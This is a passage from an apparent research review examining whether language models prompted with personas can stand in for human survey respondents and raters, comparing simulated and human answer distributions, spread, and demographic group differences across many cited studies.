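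The simulated data also misrepresented which people feel warmer or colder. When the researchers predicted the ratings from age, race, income and other characteristics, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data. Of those, 32% had the opposite sign, so a characteristic associated with warmer feelings among people was associated with colder feelings in the simulation, or the reverse. Small changes to the prompt altered the results. The same prompt also produced a different distribution of answers in July 2023 than in April, because OpenAI had changed the model in between.

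### What newer models do

All of those models are now obsolete, and newer ones might not fail in the same ways. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4 and the 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had 14 characteristics, including religion, ethnicity and occupation. The questions covered eight effects of immigration and how justifiable 19 kinds of behaviour are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In "slow" sampling, the model answered one question or small block at a time and started afresh after each. In "fast" sampling, it answered the whole questionnaire at once. The researchers simulated every respondent 30 times with each method.

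Fast sampling cost half as much as slow sampling, took 50 hours instead of 335, and was about as accurate. With both methods, the average simulated answer to a question missed the human average by about 0.4 of a human standard deviation. Both did much worse at reproducing the spread of answers, keeping on average only 24% of the human standard deviation with slow sampling and 23% with fast. An item that keeps 24% of the standard deviation has only about 6% of the human variance, because variance is the square of the standard deviation.

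| Is it justifiable? (slow sampling) | Human mean | Simulated mean | Human standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 | 0.48 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Parents beating children | 3.33 | 2.94 | 2.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

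On eight of the 27 items, including theft, bribery and terrorism, the standard deviation fell to 0.00 with both methods, meaning that virtually every simulated Singaporean gave the same answer. Some of the human spread on terrorism may come from careless answers, but carelessness is unlikely to explain why human answers about the death penalty vary so much more than simulated ones. The simulation came closest to the human spread on homosexuality, with 70% of the human standard deviation under slow sampling and 66% under fast. But slow sampling still made Singaporeans 1.66 points too accepting of homosexuality on average.

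The narrowing can remove an answer altogether. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) gave models up to 500 personas with four characteristics each and asked them to tick every answer that applied. Across three American and German questionnaires and several models, no simulated respondent ticked the answer in 66 of the 128 combinations of a model and an answer. For example, about 22% of real Americans reported a visit to an emergency room, but with two of the five models no simulated respondent did.

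More information about each person reduces the narrowing. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models Taiwanese voters' answers to 28 questions and had the models predict the voters' answers to 14 others. The prompts also stated how the whole population had answered those 14 questions. On average, the models kept 67% to 85% of the human standard deviation. A random forest, a conventional statistical method, kept 72% after being trained on other respondents to the same survey. A simpler statistical model given only demographic information kept 38%.

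Any method that always gives the most likely answer will produce too narrow a range of answers, whether or not it uses a language model. Drawing answers at random instead helps only if the model's probabilities are right. The Taiwanese prompts supplied those probabilities from human data, which a developer with entirely new questions wouldn't have.

Simulated answers can also have a realistic spread when the predictions for individual people are wrong. On whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, two of the three language models gave answers that varied slightly more than people's did. Yet the three models on average predicted only 23% of individual answers exactly, while the random forest predicted 56%. Across all the questions, the best language model was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common answer.

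*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence on whole distributions. The study used a panel that surveys the same Dutch households year after year. It built personas from 34 background characteristics and, in some versions, added a summary of the person's earlier answers or the most relevant of those answers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted the answers the same people gave from 2023 on.

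The personas brought the answers much closer to the human distributions. For GPT-5.4, the average distance was 0.53 with no information about the respondent, 0.38 with the background characteristics and 0.31 with relevant earlier answers as well (0 would mean identical distributions). The personas were about equally accurate for men and women, different age groups and different types of household. Predictions for individuals improved much less. Exact matches rose from 48% with no persona to 53% with the fullest one, and Gemini did best at 54%. When the researchers sorted respondents into clusters with similar answers, the simulated clusters bore almost no relation to the human ones.

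Jia and colleagues found that the type of question affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. The personas did best on family, politics and religion, and worse on leisure and personality. They were most accurate when most people gave the same answer, and least accurate when answers varied widely or a person's answers were unusual. A survey researcher can work around this by keeping to questions with predictable answers, but a developer studying how raters disagree needs the simulation to be accurate on questions where answers vary.

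### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models have done better at predicting how a message or other treatment changes people's answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants in each version of an experiment and used the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasts did.

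The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in Nature in July 2026 and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between predicted and actual effects remained high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorized the results. In 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, correlations were lower but similar to those of expert forecasters. The predicted effects were systematically too large, at around twice their real size according to Bickley, an economist who reviewed the work. Bickley also notes that averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

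Other kinds of experiment provide similar evidence. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the results of experiments in real-world settings. *The AI interviewer*, which reviews this work, reports their accuracy as about 78% over 276 experiments. It also describes a GPT-4 replication of 154 psychology experiments, which recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

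A simulation can predict these effects without reproducing a population, because the average effect depends only on two averages:

average effect = mean answer with the message − mean answer without it

Suppose people's support for a policy averages 50 out of 100 without a message and 54 with it, with a standard deviation of 25 in both cases. In a simulated pool, everyone answers 60 without the message and 68 with it. The pool has no spread and both averages are too high, but most of the error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The pool gets the direction right and predicts an effect of 8 instead of 4. If it doubles every other effect too, its predictions will correlate perfectly with the real effects across experiments.

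An average effect also doesn't show how people's responses differ. A message that raises everyone's support by 4 points has the same average effect as one that raises half the population's support by 14 points and lowers the other half's by 6. The same problem arises when raters score two chatbot replies, A and B. A could score 4 points higher on average because every rater scores it 4 points higher, or because half score it 14 points higher and the other half score it 6 points lower. A developer can't tell which is the case from a simulation's success at predicting average effects.

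### From survey questions to ratings of model outputs

Applying the survey results to simulated raters assumes that models have learned how different kinds of people think, that a short description of a person is enough to elicit this knowledge, and that judging a chatbot's reply is much like answering a survey question.

Models that reproduce survey answers may partly be recalling published results. Pollsters reuse a small stock of questions for years and publish the results, often broken down by group. American election surveys have included ratings of people's feelings toward groups since the 1960s, and Santurkar and colleagues covered a wide range of public opinion with 1,498 questions. By contrast, the Community Alignment dataset alone has more than 200,000 comparisons between newly generated replies. When a developer tests a new model, nobody has yet published what any group thinks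 of its outputs.

Doudkin tested for recall by calculating results for three narrow demographic groups that the survey organisation had not published. Neither simulating respondents nor asking the model directly how each group answered did better than repeating the published national figures. The test covers only three groups, but it suggests that a good match to a published table is weak evidence of accuracy for groups without one.

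Recall can't be the whole explanation, though, given the success with unpublished experiments. Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem also had GPT-4 write new personality questions from a psychiatric manual and from astrology books. According to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *研究發現 ChatGPT 能在受試者參加前 預測人格測試結果* (2026), before anyone had taken the test, GPT-4 closely predicted the average answers of 600 adults and the correlations between their answers to different questions. But in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put new questions from outside researchers to 2,000 American adults and a matching simulated sample, and the simulation failed on both political and non-political questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that result. Models can evidently predict some averages for new material, but this is weaker evidence that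 they can predict the spread of answers.

Hu and Collier's figures show that a short description of a person predicts their text ratings much less well than their presidential vote. In the Taiwanese study, predicting answers from demographics alone was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Most people who judge a chatbot's reply are like the independents whom GPT-3 predicted badly, because they have no party position to follow. Personas have the best chance of predicting judgments when a reply touches on a known division between groups, as in the DICES conversation about lynching.

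Ratings also depend on details that survey designers try to keep out of their questions. If a poll asks whether abortion should be legal, a person's religion and party strongly predict the answer. A rater might instead compare two replies that both decline to take a side, one opening with a lecture and the other with a list of clinics. The rater's view on abortion matters less here than tone, length, accuracy and perhaps a single word. A model may detect all of these details and still fail to predict which ones a particular person would notice or mind.

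Rating is more like taking part in an experiment than answering an opinion poll, because people react to a new text and researchers compare the reactions to two versions. The results of Hewitt and colleagues therefore give good reason to expect that simulated raters can often pick the reply with the higher average score. A pluralistic reward model also has to capture cases where one group prefers reply A and another prefers reply B. These are statistical interactions, and GPT-4 recovered them much less often than main effects in the psychology experiments.

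The failures seem more likely than the successes to carry over to ratings of AI outputs. A model that gives the same answer whatever persona it receives would do so on safety questions as well as survey questions. Simulated Singaporeans became unanimous on several items about fraud, theft and violence, which are also common subjects in safety ratings. A simulated pool might therefore unanimously condemn a borderline reply about benefits fraud that splits human raters. We can't estimate how often this happens from the survey figures, because ratings of chatbot replies involve different questions and scales. We need human and simulated ratings of the same replies to measure it.

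## Whether simulated raters differ from one another as much as people do

How much simulated raters differ from one another depends partly on how researchers get answers from the model. The three main methods can give very different results for the same model and question.

### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

The simplest method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) uses five runs and Ni and colleagues use ten, so the estimates are rough. When the true share of an answer is 50%, an estimate from ten runs is off by 12 percentage points on average.

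Researchers can avoid this sampling error by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answer tokens (words or pieces of words), such as the letters A, B and C. For a one-letter answer, these probabilities are the shares that repeated sampling would approach as the number of runs grew. But some companies don't reveal them, and they are less useful for models that reason before answering, because the reasoning may differ between runs and change the probabilities.

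The last method is to ask the model to estimate what percentage of raters would give each answer, for example "unsafe 58%, safe 35%, unsure 7%", instead of asking it to play a rater. A variation is to have the model write 30 simulated answers in a single reply, so that each answer can take account of the ones before it.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared these methods on American and international opinion surveys and on people's interest in reading 235 books. They told the models which group to represent, such as Democrats, and sometimes also supplied the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table gives the average total variation between the models' and humans' answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

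| Method | Total variation |
|---|---|
| Stated percentages (five models) | 0.23–0.29 |
| 30 answers in one reply (five models) | 0.28–0.33 |
| Answer-token probabilities (three models) | 0.46–0.55 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.36 |
| Everyone gives the most common human answer | 0.71 |

The token probabilities did worse than assigning every answer equal probability, because the models put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. A model can do this even when the prompt gives it the right distribution. Meister and colleagues told models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the odds given, but the models came much closer when they stated the percentages or wrote out 30 flips.

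When there are many possible answers, a model's answers can vary far less across repeated runs than in a distribution it gives in a single response. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked a model where a traveller would fly, with 300 US airports to choose from. The model named only two destinations in 300 separate runs, but listed 35 when asked once for a full distribution.

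Stated percentages are still far from perfect. GPT-4's had a total variation of 0.20 from the real answers. That was closer than the 0.25 for people whom Meister and colleagues asked to guess how each group had answered the same questions, but people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think. A second sample of the group itself would be a much stricter standard.

### Ratings that divide people

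Ni and colleagues compared stated percentages with repeated sampling for text ratings. They used five datasets covering hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They took a random sample of 1,000 items from each dataset, along with 200 divisive items on which at least a third of the raters had disagreed with the majority. The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters.

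Percentages stated directly by the model were closer to the human shares than those from repeated sampling in 92.5% of comparisons on the random samples and 98.3% on the divisive items. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority's answer. However, the comparison of shares put sampling at a disadvantage because its prompt was for the most likely human label. Each run therefore produced a guess at the majority's answer, and pooling those guesses overstates how much people agree.

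The study's main purpose was to test whether reasoning helps. Reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, teaches some models to reason at length before they answer. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1 models, which reason this way, with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models. On the divisive items, the R1 models came closer to the human shares in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped.

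Step-by-step reasoning may not itself make predictions worse. When Ni and colleagues prompted the ordinary models to reason step by step, the models' predictions on divisive items improved in 70% of comparisons. They also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's R1 and its ordinary counterpart, V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of these cases, R1's reasoning focused on the rating guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's considered how people's backgrounds might differ. Training on problems with one right answer could encourage R1's approach, but reading 40 cases can't establish the cause.

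All the models made large errors. On divisive chatbot replies, the average error in the predicted share was 27 points for ordinary models that answered at once, 20 points for ordinary models that reasoned step by step, and 24 points for the R1 models. Always predicting an even split would give an error of at most 17 points, because the minority share on these items was always between a third and a half.

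That program would have an unfair advantage because it would not have to work out which items are divisive. ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human ratings, probably had a similar advantage. It missed by only 9 points on the divisive chatbot replies, but on the random sample its predicted variance had no correlation with the human variance (0.003). The best large language model reached a correlation of 0.23 on that sample. Even a perfect predictor would score well below 1, because each reply had only a handful of human ratings.

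Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on a much wider range of human answers, from 20 datasets. Their score measures how much closer a model comes to the human shares than equal shares would:

score = 100 × (1 − TV(model, people) / TV(equal shares, people))

The score's denominator is averaged over each dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting equal shares for every answer scores 0 on average. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Extra reasoning made little difference here too, and Claude's score fell to 39.5 when it reasoned first. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose with model size, so newer models may well do better.

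SimBench includes 500 items from DICES, but they make up only 7% of the test cases that cover whole populations, so the overall score is weak evidence about safety ratings. The models did best on ordinary survey questions. On people's ratings of jokes, which are closer to ratings of chatbot replies, even the best models often did worse than a baseline that gives every answer option an equal share of responses.

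Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions to see how the effect of tuning changes with human disagreement. They measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people spread evenly over all the answers. Where people mostly agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as entropy rose and disappeared at about 0.8, above which tuning lowered the score. The DICES conversation about lynching, which split its raters 61, 35 and 8, has an entropy of 0.80.

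Some of this pattern may come from the scoring, which rewards scattered answers wherever people are evenly divided. Hu and colleagues also read the base models' token probabilities but asked the instruction-tuned models to state percentages, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the measurement method. This choice was reasonable because the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models often scored far below 0.

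In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually many ratings of chatbot replies to open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They had 25 people rate each of 750 replies from 1 to 5, and also collected 25 choices between the two replies in each of 500 pairs. Scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges correlated substantially less with people's average ratings on the replies and pairs that divided people most.

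A good judge's correlation could drop on those replies too. When people disagree about a reply, its average rating tends to fall near the middle of the scale, so the averages of divisive replies are closer together and harder to rank. An average of 25 ratings is also less precise when the ratings vary widely. Jiang and colleagues' most divisive sets were small, with 15 to 120 replies. Their result is about average ratings, not spread, but it suggests that a simulated pool may get even the average wrong on the items where its spread matters most.

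### Whether different models add different views

If one model's answers vary too little, a developer could use a different model for each simulated rater. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same judgments. Suppose n raters vote, each vote has variance σ², and any two raters' votes have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent votes, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. The correlated panel is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent votes:

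effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Here r measures how strongly two models tend to make errors on the same items. On 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, each with one reply already labeled as better, the average correlation was 0.44. The nine models therefore count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

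Kohli also used a task with richer human data, in which raters judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. Measured against the human majority, the nine models' errors correlated at 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth 2.18 effective votes. On 51 items, all nine models disagreed with the majority. If their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than one item.

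People share opinions and misreadings too, so a realistic pool of nine shouldn't amount to nine independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three datasets of this kind, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. People who share a profession may be as alike as the models. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) studied predictions of which version of a web page would win a commercial test, and found that 15 human experts counted as about 1.8 votes and a panel of 16 model votes as about 2. The task is narrow, and Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that offers such predictions.

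The nine models also matched the human distribution less well on sentence pairs where people disagreed more. Kohli divided the pairs into thirds by human disagreement. The total variation distance between the nine votes and the 100 human labels averaged 0.19 in the third with the least disagreement, 0.26 in the middle third and 0.35 in the third with the most.

Some of that distance comes from having only nine votes. If people split 75%, 20% and 5% over the three labels, the shares among nine randomly chosen people would differ from the true shares by an average total variation distance of 0.14. With a split of 50%, 40% and 10%, the average would be 0.17. Sampling error explains much of the distance where people mostly agree, but little of the increase from 0.19 to 0.35.

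A mixed panel may still help identify contested items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide human coders. The relationship was weaker in Kohli's data, where the panel's disagreement had a correlation of 0.30 with people's. This might be enough to choose items for human review, but it doesn't mean that the panel disagrees as much as people do.

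Huang and colleagues asked nine openly available models to state percentages for travel, restaurant and product choices, and found large differences between the models. Llama models of different sizes seldom agreed even on which five airports were most likely. Changing the model altered the percentages more than changing the traveller's description or the season did. Mixing models would therefore add variety, but Huang and colleagues had no human choices for comparison, so their results don't show whether that variety resembles the differences between travellers.

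A pool can also disagree about as much as people do, but over different things. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| What they rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
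|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

When rating language, the models agree with one another about as much as people do, as the first two columns show, but the last column shows that the models' shared standard is partly different from people's. Averaging the scores of several models reduced the gap but didn't close it. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated that, for language and hallucinations, even an unlimited number of similar models would match two human raters less well than a third person does. For the checkable requirements, two models were enough to match the human raters better than a third person does.

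The models' scores also varied less across answers. For language, the standard deviation of a model's scores was 0.734 times a person's. Leaving aside how harsh each rater is overall, the variance among raters on a single answer is σ²(1 − r), where σ² is the variance of a rater's scores across answers and r is the correlation between raters. The correlation was almost the same among models as among people, so the variance among the five models on a typical answer was about 0.734², or 54%, of the variance among people.

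### Why the spread is narrow

Training for reward is the best-supported explanation for why a single model's answers vary too little. In a common form of this training, the developer raises the model's expected reward but penalises it for moving away from the original model. The best possible result has a simple formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model answers "unsafe" 60% of the time and "safe" 40%, the reward for "unsafe" is higher by only 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of "unsafe" rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, so the new model's answers are nearly unanimous, with 92% "unsafe".

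Hu and colleagues tried to separate the benefits of instruction tuning from its tendency to narrow the models' answers. They estimate that tuning raised SimBench scores by 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.7 points by narrowing the answers. Replacing an instruction-tuned model with a base model would therefore usually lower the score, except on the most divisive questions.

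A model can give narrow answers even when it has information about how people disagree. In the coin experiment, the models had the correct odds and still favoured one side. Models also do better when they state percentages, which suggests that they have some knowledge of human disagreement that they don't use when they give a single answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, a technique designed to counter the tendency to give the most typical answer. The model writes several replies at once and gives a probability for each.

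Researchers sometimes word the task in a way that pushes simulated raters toward the same answer. Ni and colleagues, for example, asked for the most likely label. Asking what "a typical rater" would say has the same effect, because every simulated rater then has the same correct answer.

Shared training data might explain why models from different companies make the same mistakes, which neither reward training nor the preference for typical answers explains. In Kohli's study, the errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for models from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Jiang and colleagues found a similar convergence in writing when they had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. Nearly all the metaphors fell into two groups, centred on time as a river and time as a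 weaver. The researchers suggest that companies may use overlapping data or train on text that other models wrote, but the companies don't disclose enough to confirm this.

The items are another possible cause. *Observational Equivalence* attributes much of the disagreement between models and people to ambiguous texts and instructions, which could mislead several models in the same way. Kohli tested a version of this idea. The panel matched the human majority on 72% of the sentence pairs, while independent raters with the same individual error rates would have matched it on about 94%. Differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% to 14% of this gap. The models must share something beyond difficulty with hard items, but the test can't show whether it comes from their data, their training or how they read a particular phrase.

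### More randomness and more viewpoints

The easiest way to widen the spread of simulated ratings is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software chooses among the model's possible answers. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal.

Adjusting a model's token probabilities in this way can bring it much closer to the human distribution. When Meister and colleagues did this for GPT-4, the total variation fell from 0.55 to 0.27, almost as low as for the percentages it stated. For Llama 3 70B, it fell only from 0.50 to 0.47.

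However, one temperature can't suit every item. In the earlier example, the original model called a reply unsafe 60% of the time, and the trained model did so 92% of the time. If 60% of people also call that reply unsafe, a temperature of about 6 restores the human share. But for a reply that 99% of people call unsafe, the same training would raise the model's share from 99% to 99.9%, and a temperature of 6 would reduce it to 75%. A quarter of the simulated raters would then call the reply safe, compared with 1% of people. If the model favours the wrong answer, a higher temperature also leaves that answer in the lead.

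Even when sampling temperature produces the right share of each answer, it adds no viewpoints. It makes each simulated rater less predictable, which adds noise rather than lasting differences between groups or individuals. AlpacaFarm reverses a quarter of the choices at random, which has a similar effect. Drawing answers from accurate stated percentages gives better shares on each item, but drawing separately for each item still loses how a rater's answers to different items are related.

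Higher temperatures often don't produce much variety. In Huang and colleagues' airport test, raising the temperature hardly narrowed the gap between sampled and stated destinations. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2, with a filter to remove very unlikely words, and compared pairs of each model's replies to the same request. They found that 61% of the pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, on a scale where unrelated replies score between 0.1 and 0.2. When Kohli raised the temperature of the nine models from 0 to 0.5, the effective number of votes went from 2.18 to 2.17.

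Mukherjee and colleagues show that training can also increase the spread of models' scores without bringing the scores much closer to people's. They trained three models on human ratings of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Training raised the standard deviation of the models' scores from 0.32 to 1.07 times that of the human ratings, but raised the correlation between the models' scores and people's only from 0.08 to 0.13.

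## Whether personas reproduce the differences between demographic groups

A simulated pool can match the amount of disagreement among human raters but have the wrong raters disagreeing. If simulated Black raters object to replies that real Black raters accept, a reward model for that group will learn the wrong preferences. Researchers usually give the model demographic profiles to simulate the differences between raters, and they can check the results against ratings from people who fit those profiles.

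### The test a profile has to pass

Adding a profile to a prompt should change the model's ratings by as much as the named group differs from all raters:

mean rating with the profile − mean rating without it = group's mean rating − all raters' mean rating

Simulated differences between groups should match the human differences in direction and size, and on the same items. In the DICES conversation about lynching, 59% of all raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters. A Black profile should therefore raise the share of "unsafe" answers by 11 percentage points, and a White profile should lower it by 23. On a reply that both groups judge alike, neither profile should change the share. A Black profile that added 11 points to every reply would match Black raters on the lynching conversation but not on replies where the groups agree.

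A model can rate an item too high or too low for everyone, or it can misestimate how a group's ratings differ from everyone else's. Overall accuracy combines these two errors, so a model can match a group's ratings fairly well without capturing anything distinctive about the group.

### Offensiveness, politeness and intimacy

Occhipinti and colleagues ran this test on 23 open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, including 11 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They compared the models with 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave to 7,210 texts. The raters judged how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite work emails were and how intimate Twitter posts were. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each of the five possible answers, first without a profile and then with profiles that included one or two of a rater's gender, age, race and education.

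Even without a profile, the models generally matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones and college-educated raters better than others, but they matched men and women about equally well. On the similarity score from 0 to 1, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in instruction-tuned ones. With only one rating per group for each text, the gap shrank a lot in base models and reversed in a few of them. It also shrank in instruction-tuned models, but every one of them still matched White raters better than Black raters.

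Adding a profile improved the average match for 10 of the 11 base models. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. In base models, profiles moved the ratings closer to those of every group. In instruction-tuned models, they moved the ratings closer to those of White raters, men and people with a high-school or college education, and further from those of Black raters, Asian raters, women and people with graduate degrees. The match fell most for Black raters, by 0.033 across the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, it fell by 0.087 on offensiveness.

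The sizes of the shifts help explain this. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored offensiveness 0.052 above the average of all raters, or about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. A Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080, about 1.5 times as much. Women scored offensiveness only 0.003 above the average, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. On politeness, Asian raters scored 0.027 below the average, but an Asian profile raised the models' ratings by 0.029.

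Part of each shift may come from adding any profile at all, so the table subtracts one profile's shift from another's, using Occhipinti and colleagues' figures. This removes whatever the two shifts share and leaves the simulated gap between the groups. The gaps are approximate because the groups didn't all rate the same texts.

| Gap in mean rating | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
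|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White, offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Black minus White, politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Black minus White, intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Asian minus White, offensiveness | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| Asian minus White, politeness | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Asian minus White, intimacy | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |
| Women minus men, offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
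| Women minus men, politeness | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Women minus men, intimacy | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

By this measure the instruction-tuned models do somewhat better than their separate shifts suggest. They order the two groups correctly in six of the nine comparisons, and two of the gaps are close to the right size. But they exaggerate the Black–White gap on offensiveness by half and reverse it on politeness. The models evidently have some information about how groups differ, but a developer couldn't tell which gaps to trust without the human ratings.

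Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but model size had almost no correlation with how much a profile helped (0.016). *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found persona prompting unreliable. Results from persona prompting varied more than those from any other prompting strategy, were often the worst, and sometimes moved systematically in the wrong direction.

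### Why a general shift can look like success

A demographic profile can shift a model's ratings in the wrong direction for its group and still bring them closer to the group's real ratings. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, models without a profile underrated politeness, averaging 0.38 when people averaged 0.58. Asian raters averaged about 0.55, so an Asian profile should have lowered the ratings slightly relative to having no profile. Instead, it raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings from roughly 0.38 to 0.41. This reduced the error from 0.17 to 0.14 because it offset part of the models' much larger underrating of politeness across all groups.

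The same thing happened across the politeness task. Profiles that raised the ratings more tended to improve the match with human ratings more (a correlation of 0.75), although only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction of their group's actual difference. On offensiveness, raising the ratings moved the instruction-tuned models further from human ratings (the correlation between the upward shift and the improvement was −0.93).

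The Reddit comment about religious old men shows the effect on a single item. The four men and four women who rated it had the same mean, 0.375, so neither profile should have changed the mean. Llama 70B's answers averaged 0.62 without a profile, 0.36 with a male profile and 0.05 with a female one. The similarity score still improved with both profiles, from 0.76 to 0.91 for men and from 0.64 to 0.67 for women. With the female profile, the model gave 84% probability to "not offensive at all", an answer only two of the four women chose.

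A better score after adding a profile is therefore weak evidence that the model has adopted a group's perspective. Swapping the profiles is a simple control. If ratings made with a Black profile match White raters just as well as ratings made with a White profile do, the improvement does not depend on the race given in the profile.

### How often simulated groups agree

Another test is whether two simulated groups agree with each other as often as the real groups do. Piot and Parapar (2026) ran this test in *From Self to Other*, using comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter that people of known backgrounds had labeled for hate speech. They compared each human group's majority verdict with one verdict from each persona. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

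| Groups compared | Comments | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemo 12B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1,697 | 0.649 | 0.258 | 0.678 | 0.135 |
| White and Black | 213 | 0.760 | 0.512 | 0.707 | 0.262 |
| Christian and atheist | 304 | 0.645 | 0.000 | 0.673 | 0.301 |
| Liberal and conservative | 96 | 0.812 | 0.209 | 0.328 | 0.395 |
| Straight and gay | 102 | 0.863 | 0.550 | 0.884 | 0.292 |

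The Llama and Qwen personas disagreed far more than the people they represented. Kappa is 0 whenever one group gives the same verdict on every comment, so the kappa of exactly 0 between Llama's Christian and atheist personas doesn't necessarily mean that they held opposing views.

Nemo's figures look much better, with four of the five close to the human ones, but its verdicts were almost unrelated to people's. Piot and Parapar compared Nemo's simulated men with the majority of real women and found a kappa of −0.03, the same as against the majority of all raters. Nemo's simulated men and women agreed with each other about as often as real men and women do, but on different comments. A pool can pass a test of how much groups disagree without reproducing their judgments, so the test is useful only alongside a check of the pool's judgments on individual items.

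The models could also produce opposite gender differences where human annotators showed none. Both men and women among the human annotators classed one racist comment as hate speech. Llama's simulated men did too, but its simulated women did not. With Nemo and Qwen, the simulated women classed it as hate speech and the simulated men did not.

People's verdicts also depend on whom a comment attacks. Black raters agreed more with everyone else about comments aimed at Black people than about other comments (a kappa of 0.669 against 0.473), while White raters agreed less with everyone else about comments aimed at White people (0.307 against 0.511). Llama's Black persona also showed higher agreement on comments aimed at Black people (0.272 against 0.192), but its White persona showed higher agreement, rather than lower, on comments aimed at White people. Neither of the other models reproduced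 the pattern consistently.

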